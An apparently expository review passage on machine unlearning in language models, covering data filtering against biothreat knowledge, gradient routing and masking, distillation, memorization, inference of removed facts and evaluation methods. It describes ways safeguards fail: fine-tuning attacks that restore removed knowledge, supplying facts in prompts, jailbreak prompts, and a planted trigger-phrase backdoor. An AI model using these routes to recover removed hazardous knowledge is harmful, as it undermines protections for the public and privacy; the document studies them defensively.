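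A developer also can't always tell whether an output is good or bad by looking at it. A system that suggests molecules for new drugs is useful because it reduces the expertise that drug discovery requires, but whether a suggested molecule is a medicine or a poison may become clear only in laboratory experiments and trials. A model may also help a user who already has a dangerous recipe just by explaining the parts the user doesn't understand.

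A user can also supply the removed material in the prompt, which Shumailov and colleagues call "ununlearning". A model that has lost its knowledge of virology but can still reason about a scientific paper may answer much as it did before if the paper is in its prompt. Bogen and colleagues note that WMDP's multiple-choice questions don't test for this.

An input filter can check the pasted text, which unlearning can't affect. It still has to separate a student's question from an attacker's, and the two may be identical. But a company that runs its own system can also consider the rest of the conversation, and it can let a verified vaccine laboratory ask questions that it blocks for everyone else. Once the parameters are public, the developer can no longer treat users differently, and any knowledge it leaves in the model for the laboratory is also available to the attacker.

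## The view that knowledge has to be kept out or kept separable during training

A developer could avoid this problem by publishing the parameters of a model that never learned about pathogens. Some researchers therefore think developers should deal with dangerous knowledge before or during training. Nobody can uncover knowledge that a model never acquired, and if training confines a subject to known parameters, the developer can delete them. Unlearning after training is harder because the knowledge is spread across parameters that the model also uses for other things.

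### Two models with the same outputs

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from an experiment in which unlearning worked about as well as it could. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. The second model is the retrained reference for forgetting Korean.

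They then fine-tuned the bilingual model to copy the reference model's predictions on both languages. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(P_ref ‖ P_θ) = Σᵥ P_ref(v) · log(P_ref(v) / P_θ(v))

The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and it is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Fine-tuning brought the loss close to zero, so anyone comparing the two models' outputs would have concluded that the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when Lee and colleagues trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

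They also trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same reference, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The two copies had almost the same outputs and differed only in their starting parameters, so the faster one must have kept something useful for Korean in its parameters. The result was the same when the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The copies might still have differed on text that Lee and colleagues didn't use. But most unlearning methods have no reference model to copy, so they are unlikely to match one more closely than these copies did.

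### Filtering the pretraining data

The simplest way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to remove documents about that subject before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Other open studies from the same period used models with fewer than two billion. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

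Their filter had two stages. For the first, they used a language model to extract a list of telltale terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage. The rest went to a classifier, a smaller language model fine-tuned on 198,184 examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and general text. The filter removed documents that the classifier scored above a threshold. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

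O'Brien and colleagues compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. Their strong filter removed every document that the list of terms flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a final stage of training on higher-quality text. Their weak filter used the classifier only in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models repeated a little of their data.

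Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a score well above chance (25%) doesn't prove that a model knows any biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a separate test that measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models scored at about chance on this test and showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

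They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better on the other test. So if nobody tampers with the model, filtering has no clear advantage over circuit breaking, which takes much less compute.

Filtering's advantage appeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on WMDP's forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted for the whole run, more than ten times as long as the models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which was not about biothreats, also quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biothreats.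 One would expect this if circuit breaking had only hidden the knowledge.

The longest attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so an attacker could easily keep going for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker might run short of good training data. Even WMDP was expensive to develop, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would probably be harder to assemble. But they admit that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a collection relates to the harm it could do. An attacker who had such a collection could also learn from it without the model.

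Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered and unfiltered models all did well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract, so a developer may want both defences. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the abstract.

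This weakness can be useful to a company that runs its own system. The company could keep sensitive papers in a separate database and let the model search them only when it is working for a verified vaccine laboratory.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Two other studies from 2025 filtered out toxic and other harmful text and found that some attacks worked better on the resulting models than on unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because specialist facts come from few documents, while producing abusive text requires no particular facts. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores.

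By August 2025, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these statements whether the companies' models lack dangerous knowledge the way the experimental models do.

### Sending a subject to parameters that can be deleted

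Every filter makes mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If these rates held across the training data, then for every 1,000 hazardous documents, the filter would remove 980 along with about 1,250 harmless ones, and the model would still train on the remaining 20 hazardous documents.

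Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that tolerates missed documents better. The model trains on every document, but the developer controls which parameters each document can change. Training normally works backwards from the loss to calculate how each value inside the network contributed to it. Gradient routing changes this calculation:

Gᵥ = Σᵤ αᵥᵤ · Gᵤ · ∂u/∂v

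Here v is a value inside the network, each u is a value computed directly from it, and Gᵥ is the signal that training uses to adjust the parameters that produce v. If every α is 1, training proceeds as usual. Setting an α to 0 blocks the signal along that path. The developer sets the α values so that documents labelled as hazardous mostly change one reserved region of the network, then deletes that region after training.

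The reserved region can also take in knowledge from unlabelled hazardous documents, which Cloud and colleagues call *absorption*. Suppose a developer labels only half of the papers on a virus. Training on the labelled papers builds features in the reserved region that help predict text about the virus. These features also help predict the unlabelled papers, so the model's error on those papers is already small, and training on them causes little change outside the reserved region. In one experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to a single number in the model's activations. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

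The researchers' main test of gradient routing used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The aim was to make the model forget stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When some of these stories were unlabelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of the forgotten stories. When all of them were labelled, filtering was the most robust method, and gradient routing matched RMU only after the researchers allowed for the general damage it had done. Gradient routing is therefore worth considering mainly when labels are incomplete. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed.

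The evidence from a larger model of 0.7 billion parameters is weaker. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and then deleted the reserved region. This raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology documents and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. They fine-tuned the model briefly on web text to repair the damage, then retrained it on two of the biology documents. The remaining increases were 0.18 on biology and 0.03 on web text. An increase of 0.18 means the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability on average, so it still knew a good deal about virology.

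Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. They divide the parameters into θ_forget, a small part reserved for the unwanted subject, and θ_retain, which is everything else. The training procedure depends on how the developer has labelled the text:

- For text labelled as unwanted, the developer calculates the gradient normally but sets the part for θ_retain to zero, so only θ_forget changes.
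- For text labelled as wanted, the developer sets θ_forget to zero while the model makes its predictions, so θ_retain learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text can change both parts.

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters, θ_forget, to zero. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which disrupted updates to other parameters and still let unwanted text change some parameters outside the reserved region. Masking the parameter updates directly avoids both problems.

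To measure how much unwanted knowledge gets through, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, about 0.7% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. With filtering, any text the filter misses has its full effect on the model.

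Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, so masking might tolerate more mistakes in larger models. Shilov and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow, in which case filters for larger models would have to be more accurate. But even the largest of the models they tested is tiny, so we can't be confident that leakage keeps falling with size.

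In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia's own topic labels, which inevitably miss some biology in articles on other subjects. They compared masking with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. Reaching the same general performance as an ordinary model took about 5% or 6% more computation.

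They then retrained each model on a mix of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never had anything removed.

| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

These steps can't be compared with the 10,000 in *Deep Ignorance*, because each contains over eight times as much text on the target subject. Token counts are more informative. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia text, or about 137 million. Restoring knowledge of biology after masking or strict filtering took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original model had trained on, which is close to teaching the subject again. After RMU, a tenth as much was enough.

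The masked model was resistant partly because it was slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues adjusted for this, its recovery in the later stages was about the same as the weakly filtered model's. They also measured only how well the models predicted text, because WMDP scores aren't meaningful for models this small. Unlike filtering, masking produces two models from one training run, so the developer can give the complete model to the vaccine laboratory and publish the version without the reserved parameters.

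### Distilling an unlearned model into a new one

In the Korean experiment, the copy that started from random parameters was as robust as the reference model. Developers rarely have a reference model, but they can make an imperfect substitute by applying a standard unlearning method to their existing model. They can then train a new model to copy the substitute's predictions, which is called *distillation*. The new model starts with none of the substitute's parameters, so it should not pick up any knowledge that remains in the substitute but never appears in its predictions.

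Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods, including RMU. In each case, the new model relearned the forgotten subject more slowly than the unlearned model it had copied, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the quality of the unlearned model. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left accuracy at 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. Another method, which makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible, left accuracy at 80% and 1.3%, respectively. Distillation after RMU produced a less robust model than distillation after this other method.

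Training a new model from scratch takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage a copy of the unlearned model and repair it by distillation, a method they call UNDO:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is a set of random parameters, β controls their size, and α controls how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0, the copy is undamaged, and with α and β both equal to 1, it is completely random. They measure robustness as

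(P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where each P is a model's performance on the forgotten subject after retraining. A score of 0 means that UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a score of 1 means that it was as good as retraining on perfectly filtered data. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation used. For arithmetic, it improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched filtered retraining with 60–80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

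UNDO was less impressive on WMDP. Applied to Google's Gemma-2-2B, it made the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of text they used for distillation, which was 0.015% of the size of the original pretraining data. A company with all of its pretraining data and more computing power might do better, but Lee and colleagues haven't tested this.

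Many companies already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning before distillation would add little to their costs. They could also wait until after pretraining to decide what to remove, whereas a filter or a reserved region would require them to decide earlier.

### How wording and grouping affect later unlearning

A developer who plans to unlearn after training can still make the job easier by preparing the data. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, changing only how they worded and grouped the facts. They then tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent or task vectors. For task vectors, they trained a copy of the model intensively on the facts to be forgotten, then subtracted the resulting change from the original parameters.

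Facts were harder to remove when the training data gave them in three wordings and gave the facts to be kept in only one. They were easier to remove when only the facts to be kept had several wordings. Unlearning was more effective overall when all the facts had several wordings. If the first result carries over to pretraining, it is another reason well-known facts are hard to remove.

How facts were grouped into paragraphs also mattered. One paragraph in the data describes Richard Perry, an airline pilot born in Maryland in 1956, and his wife, children and parents. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in a preprint of the same paper, score how selectively a method removes one such fact while keeping the rest. A score of 0.5 means that wanted and unwanted facts disappear at the same rate, and higher scores are better. When a method had to remove one fact from a paragraph and keep the others, most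 scores were close to 0.5.

Removing everything about a person worked better. For Llama-2-7B, it raised the score for gradient ascent on the original paragraphs from 0.53 to 0.66. Writing each fact as a separate sentence also helped, raising one of the scores for task vectors from 0.56 to 0.69. In the woman's case, this suggests the company could unlearn a whole email more easily than only the garage code in it.

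Wu and colleagues suggest that developers give facts in several wordings and separate those that someone may later want removed. But varied wording also teaches the model the facts more thoroughly, so private facts are easier to extract until someone asks for their deletion. In the preprint, varying the wording raised the average probability Llama-2-7B gave to facts in an unseen wording from 0.47 to 0.68. The experiments also covered only fine-tuning, because pretraining on controlled data would have been too expensive.

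### The developer has to decide in advance

Filtering and gradient routing work only if the developer knows what to exclude before training starts. That is a reasonable assumption for pathogens, which researchers already worry about, but not for a danger that nobody recognises until the model is in use. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, add that hazardous knowledge can also enter a model when another company fine-tunes it. The original developer's filter has no effect on that data.

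They also object that filtering out a concept removes its harmless uses. O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability, but their filter targeted a narrow subject. Cloud and colleagues point out that biology as a whole includes much of the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. A narrow filter might leave enough of that knowledge for an attacker, and one broad enough to prevent this might make the model useless for biology. They hope gradient routing offers a better compromise, but accept that removing a capability may necessarily harm others that depend on the same knowledge.

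Kale and Harris's own results still favour prevention where it is possible. They fine-tuned two models only on harmless uses of concepts such as cybersecurity, and compared them with models that had trained on both harmless and harmful uses and then unlearned the harmful ones. The models fine-tuned only on harmless uses were much better at answering harmless questions helpfully while avoiding harmful answers to other questions.

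These approaches are much less useful to the woman, because she makes her request after the company has trained the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of celebrities, some of whom may want a model to forget family details from their Wikipedia pages while others don't mind. A company can't anticipate every such preference or reserve a separate region of the network for everyone who might complain. SISA was designed for unexpected requests, but it works poorly when there are many.

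The company could wait for her request and then use UNDO, but the strongest version needs 60–80% of the computation of retraining and doesn't guarantee that her emails no longer affect the model. Since she can identify the emails, the company could instead remove them from the data and use the extra 20–40% to retrain, which does guarantee this.

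## Does removing the examples remove the knowledge?

Retraining without the woman's emails guarantees that they no longer affect the model, but the model may still learn some of the same information from other texts. Researchers can measure how much of the information in the emails the original model had learned from them alone.

### Memorization and cross-influence

In 2020, Feldman defined a *memorization score* for a single training example. For example i, with input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ, Triantafillou and colleagues write it as

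mem(i) = P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | f trained on D] − P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | f trained on D∖{i}]

Here f is a trained model, and the probabilities are over the random choices in training. The score is how much including the example in training changes the model's probability of success on that example.

Suppose a training record contains a plumber's phone number, and a prompt gives all but the last two digits. Models trained with the record complete the number correctly with probability 0.90. Models trained without it do so with probability 0.02, because they have learned from other records that only 50 of the 100 possible endings are in use. The score is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. Perfect data unlearning should lower the probability to 0.02 rather than zero.

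Suppose the example is a web page that says Paris is the capital of France. Models complete that sentence correctly with probability 0.99 whether or not the page was in their training data, so the page's score is zero. Even perfectly unlearning the page would leave that probability at 0.99.

Adding the scores of single examples doesn't give the effect of removing them all. If two websites list the plumber's number, each page may have a score near zero, since a model trained without one page can learn the number from the other. Removing both lowers the number's probability from 0.90 to 0.02. Differentially private training has a similar limit, because a guarantee of ε for one document weakens to kε for k documents. An ε of 0.1 becomes 10 for a hundred documents, which guarantees almost nothing because it allows probabilities to differ by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

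Unusual examples tend to have the highest scores. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat as a chair, a model will give that label only if it trained on that picture.

Removing an example can also affect the model's performance on other examples. Kulynych and colleagues (2025) measure this as *cross-influence*:

xinf(i, j) = P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ | f trained on D] − P[f(xⱼ) = yⱼ | f trained on D∖{i}]

Cross-influence is calculated with the same subtraction, but the models are tested on a different example, j. For example, one of the woman's emails might explain that her firm calls its Leeds warehouse "K7", while dozens of her colleagues' memos use the code without explaining it. If models trained with her email answer a question about one of those memos correctly with probability 0.80, and models trained without it do so with probability 0.10, the email's cross-influence on that memo is 0.70.

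Triantafillou and colleagues use the two measures to list three outcomes of data unlearning. If the forget set's memorization scores and cross-influence are both low, as with the page about Paris, the model shouldn't change. If memorization scores are high but cross-influence is low, as with the plumber's record, the model should lose only the forget set. If both are high, as with the K7 email, the model should also get worse at other examples.

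They don't list the remaining combination, but it seems possible. A model might know the answer to a famous mathematical problem from many pages, while the worked solution on one page helps it with harder problems. If the model perfectly unlearned that page, it would still answer the famous problem correctly but do worse on the harder ones.

### Texts that come back after retraining

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers remove memorized texts and retrain the model, in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages.

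The researchers deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

They could do so mainly because near-copies remained in the data. One passage, from a website about surnames, contains questions about where "the Irish McSweeney family" came from and what its coat of arms is. The site's page on the English Ragsdale family has the same questions, so a model trained on that page can complete the McSweeney page by copying the surname from the prompt. Liu and colleagues checked a few randomly chosen passages that had been reproduced and found near-copies of each. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the same kind of test on another model, OLMo-2-1B, turned up many software licences and other boilerplate.

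Developers often decide whether a text is in the training data by looking for shared sequences of words, called *n-grams*. Liu and colleagues count a text as a member of the training data if it shares at least one run of n consecutive tokens with any training document. If n is 50, a 50-token passage is a member only if the data contain an exact copy, so a near-copy with a different surname or year doesn't count.

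A smaller n catches more near-copies but also removes more unrelated text. At n = 5, the filter deleted about 31% of the training tokens, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter. The retrained models still completed about 1% of the passages. These were increasingly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen a copy.

Someone can also evade the definition on purpose. If you replace every fifth token of an article with a random one, the copy shares no run of five tokens with the original, although four-fifths of the article is intact. A model trained on many such copies, each with different tokens replaced, can learn the whole article. Liu and colleagues tried this with texts too recent for their models to have seen. They replaced about half the tokens in each copy of one text, a social media post. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned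 on these copies could complete the original word for word.

The 40% figure probably overstates the risk for private text. Liu and colleagues tested only passages that a model had already memorized from the openings of web pages, and many of those pages follow templates, which would not supply the woman's garage code. But the result weakens one of the main attractions of the strictest view, that the company only has to identify her texts without interpreting them. If a colleague has forwarded an email with a few words changed, someone has to decide whether that copy is also hers, and counting overlapping words isn't enough to tell.

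Image generators have the same problem. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include personal photographs in which he appears, such as pictures taken at Disney World. When a user types "Mickey Mouse", the model can draw something that a court might find substantially similar to him.

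CommonCanvas can stand in for a model that a company retrained after removing every unlicensed picture of Mickey Mouse, though it isn't itself an unlearned model. In that hypothetical case, data unlearning would have succeeded, but concept unlearning would also have required removing the holiday photographs.

In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that researchers should stop using the retrained model as the standard and instead guarantee a limit on how often a model produces unwanted outputs. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but is certified not to reveal it than one that never trained on the data but may reveal it anyway. They also object that two models with nearly the same parameters can behave very differently. That is a good objection to measuring the distance between parameters, but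 it doesn't apply to the (ε, δ) definition, which limits how differently the unlearned and retrained models can do on any test. Their stronger argument is that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without ever training on it, so a model retrained without that content could do the same.

### When only part of the bad data is known

In these examples, the company knew which texts or pictures it wanted to remove but missed other sources of the same knowledge. In other cases, a company may know only some of the training examples it wants to remove. Goel and colleagues call this *partial discovery* and showed that existing methods fail when the forget set holds only some of the corrupted data.

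Even perfect data unlearning can leave behind what the removed examples taught. Suppose an attacker plants 1,000 examples that teach a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears, and the developer finds 500 of them. A model retrained without those 500 can still learn the misbehaviour from the rest, and an unlearning method that matches this retrained model exactly will preserve it. To remove the misbehaviour, the method has to generalize from the examples the developer found to those the developer missed.

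How well a method generalizes may depend on how statistically regular the corruption is. Triantafillou and colleagues cite research on this by Schoepf and colleagues (2025). If all the planted examples contain the same phrase, 500 of them may be enough to identify what the rest have in common, whereas 500 of 1,000 randomly mislabelled pictures reveal very little about the others. Triantafillou and colleagues leave open what share of the relevant examples a developer needs to find, and when it is better to keep looking for the rest than to rely on a method to generalize.

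### Facts that a model can work out again

Even when no remaining document states the removed fact, the model can sometimes infer it from other facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model can still state that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone can deduce the removed fact from those two.

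Wu and colleagues say that a method has *deeply unlearned* a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

K is the set of facts the model knew before unlearning, U is the set of facts the method removed, and R is a set of rules, such as "if Y's father is X's husband, Y is X's child". Ω contains every fact that follows from the remaining facts under those rules. To forget that Wyatt is Camila's child, the model must lose that fact and either the fact about Wyatt's father or the one about Camila's husband. There can be several *minimal* sets of facts to remove, meaning sets that no longer work if any one fact is left out.

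To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues created 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on these facts, then tried to remove one fact at a time with each of four methods: gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors, and Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method. They measured *recall*, the largest share that the method removed of any minimal set, and *accuracy*, the share of other facts that survived.

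Gradient ascent could remove only the target fact without much damage. Also removing the facts that supported it was much harder, because one target could require the model to lose more than ten facts. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and the share of other facts kept, even averaged over single-fact requests. Gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B came closest, but the model forgot 23% of the other facts when recall reached at least 0.8.

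Even this threshold is generous, because removing a minimal set prevents someone from deducing the target only if the method removes all of it. If recall is below 1, the target can still be deduced. The methods other than Eldan and Russinovich's did better on the two larger models. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because larger models better capture how facts are related.

Outside an invented family, the deductions are less certain. For example, Xavier could have had Wyatt in an earlier marriage. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. Meteorites form craters too, so a user could conclude only that Mount Fuji is probably a volcano. The model may also have low confidence in the supporting facts.

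*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) takes this uncertainty into account with a method called DUMIC. DUMIC first looks for chains of facts in the model that lead to the target. It prompts the model for facts about a person, follows the names in the answers, and adds names that it decodes from the model's internal activations. Another language model then checks whether each chain supports the target. Finally, DUMIC chooses the facts to remove by calculating a *minimum cut*, which is the set of facts that breaks every chain and has the lowest total confidence from the model.

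Suppose the target is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. The model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.6 that Arthur is Ginny's father, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.7 that Molly is Ginny's mother. The target can be deduced through either Arthur or Molly, so both chains must be broken. The minimum cut removes the two facts about Ginny, whose confidences total 1.3, rather than the two about Ron, which total 1.7. The model therefore has to forget who Ginny's parents are in order to forget that she is Ron's sister.

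Wang and colleagues tested the method on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters in each of two recent models. The table shows the results when they used gradient ascent to remove the chosen facts. The chain score is 0 if the model is as confident as before in the weakest fact of every chain, and 1 if every chain contains a fact that the model now gets wrong. "Nearby" is the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer didn't change.

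| Facts to remove | Qwen3.5-27B: chains | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby | Gemma4-31B: chains | Gemma4-31B: nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

On Gemma, removing every supporting fact changed the model's answers to all the nearby questions. The minimum cut avoided this but left many chains usable. On Qwen, removing only the targets gave a chain score of 0.799. The score covers only the supporting facts, so gradient ascent must have damaged many facts that were not targets. When Wang and colleagues trained only low-rank adapters, the same procedure scored 0.109. Whether these chains survive therefore depends heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the model.

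The method also works less well for larger requests. Averaged over five unlearning methods, the chain score on Qwen fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that their search missed more of the chains for the added targets. Their score doesn't show whether the model would combine the remaining facts to reach the target.

A user can restore a broken chain of facts by typing the missing one into the prompt. If a model can no longer name Camila's husband, a user who knows his name can supply it and ask whether he has any children. Shumailov and colleagues described this in 2024 as *ununlearning*, and it also works on models trained on filtered data. Removing more facts from the parameters can't prevent it as long as the model can still reason from facts in the prompt.

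On the strictest view, neither inference nor ununlearning counts as a failure. A model trained without the sentence about Camila's child could make the same deduction from the other two facts. But Camila wants nobody to find out, so for her the model has failed whether it recalls the fact or deduces it.

### How probability shifts to a paraphrase

Gradient ascent and NPO make one wording of a fact less likely, but not necessarily other wordings. The model may therefore still produce the fact in different words, which is much easier than inferring it by combining several facts.

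Let p_v be the probability of each possible next token v. If gradient ascent could directly adjust the scores from which the model computes these probabilities, a small step of size η against the token y would change them by

Δs_y = −η · (1 − p_y)

Δs_v = +η · p_v, for every other token v

The step lowers the score of y and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability. The largest increase therefore goes to the second most likely token, which often means the same thing as the first.

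For the sentence "Xavier is Wyatt's ___", a model might give "father" a probability of 0.6, "dad" 0.3 and "uncle" 0.1. If gradient ascent lowers the probability of "father" to 0.01, that of "dad" rises above 0.74, which is what it would be if "dad" and "uncle" shared the remaining 0.99 in their original proportions. It rises further because each step also raises the score of "dad" faster than that of "uncle". The model then almost never produces the forget-set sentence "Xavier is Wyatt's father", but it usually gives the same information.

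NPO pushes the probabilities in the same direction and mainly differs in slowing down sooner. But training changes parameters rather than individual scores, and "father" and "dad" depend on many of the same parameters, so a step against one could also lower the probability of the other. Whether it does has to be measured, and in the 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, the paraphrases remained likely. To address this, they suppressed what they call the model's beliefs as well as the target responses.

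Triantafillou and colleagues question whether this is a failure of NPO, because nobody has established whether NPO is meant for data unlearning or concept unlearning. They think Li and colleagues wanted concept unlearning. But if the forget set was the model's only source for a fact, a model retrained without it wouldn't be able to state the fact in any wording. So a model that no longer completes "the garage code is" with the woman's code, but still completes "to open the garage, enter" with the same four digits, has failed at data unlearning too.

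### Losing the concept but still revealing the document

Conversely, a model may show no knowledge of a concept under any questioning and still reveal that a particular document was in its training data. This possibility is consistent with Bogen and colleagues' argument that suppression is no substitute for removal, though they don't support that argument with measurements.

Suppose a model learned about a rare disease from a hospital's patient records, and the developer then made it unlearn the disease. The model now scores no better than guessing on every question about symptoms, causes and treatment. But those questions don't cover other details in the records, such as a doctor's phrasing, the layout of a form or the date of an appointment. If the model's loss on one patient's record is much lower or much higher than on similar records it never trained on, an attacker can infer that the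 record was in the training data, and therefore that the patient probably had the disease.

This can happen because the developer tested concept unlearning only with questions. If S-full included all the patient records and the model were indistinguishable from one trained without S-full, membership inference would do no better on it than on a model that had never seen the records. A developer who wants to keep a model from helping with a pathogen may not care whether an attacker can identify one of the papers it was trained on, but unlearning a patient's records is supposed to prevent that kind of identification.

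## Can the answer still be drawn out by asking differently?

In most evaluations of unlearning, evaluators ask the model each question once, in one wording, and score the answer it gives under *greedy decoding*, which picks the most probable token at every step. Greedy decoding makes results easy to reproduce but reveals little about the model's other likely answers. Suppose a model gives the woman's garage code a probability of 0.45 and a wrong code 0.46. Greedy decoding returns the wrong code every time, so the evaluator concludes that the model has forgotten the right one.

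Users reword and repeat their questions, and most chat systems choose tokens partly at random. Evaluators can reproduce these conditions without further training the model.

### Eight tests of the Harry Potter model

Lynch, Guo and colleagues were among the first to set out the problem, in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024). None of the 17 earlier papers they surveyed had tried asking in another language or using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. They ran eight tests, five of which change only what the evaluator asks, on the model that Eldan and Russinovich had trained to forget Harry Potter.

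They began with Eldan and Russinovich's own familiarity score, for which GPT-4 grades how much the model's continuation of a passage reveals about the books. The unlearned model scored about 0.09, 77% below the original, whereas Eldan and Russinovich had reported a fall of about 98%.

Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian didn't undo the unlearning. The original and unlearned models both scored much lower on the translated prompts, and the unlearned model still scored below the original. Lynch and colleagues think the unlearning carried over to other languages, though the original model was too weak in Spanish and Russian for them to be sure. Another paper from 2024 found that the same unlearned model gave the facts when asked in Russian. The two results may be compatible, because continuing a story in the style of the books is a different task from answering a question about them.

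The unlearned model's familiarity rose modestly under two jailbreak prompts, and also when the prompt included the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series.

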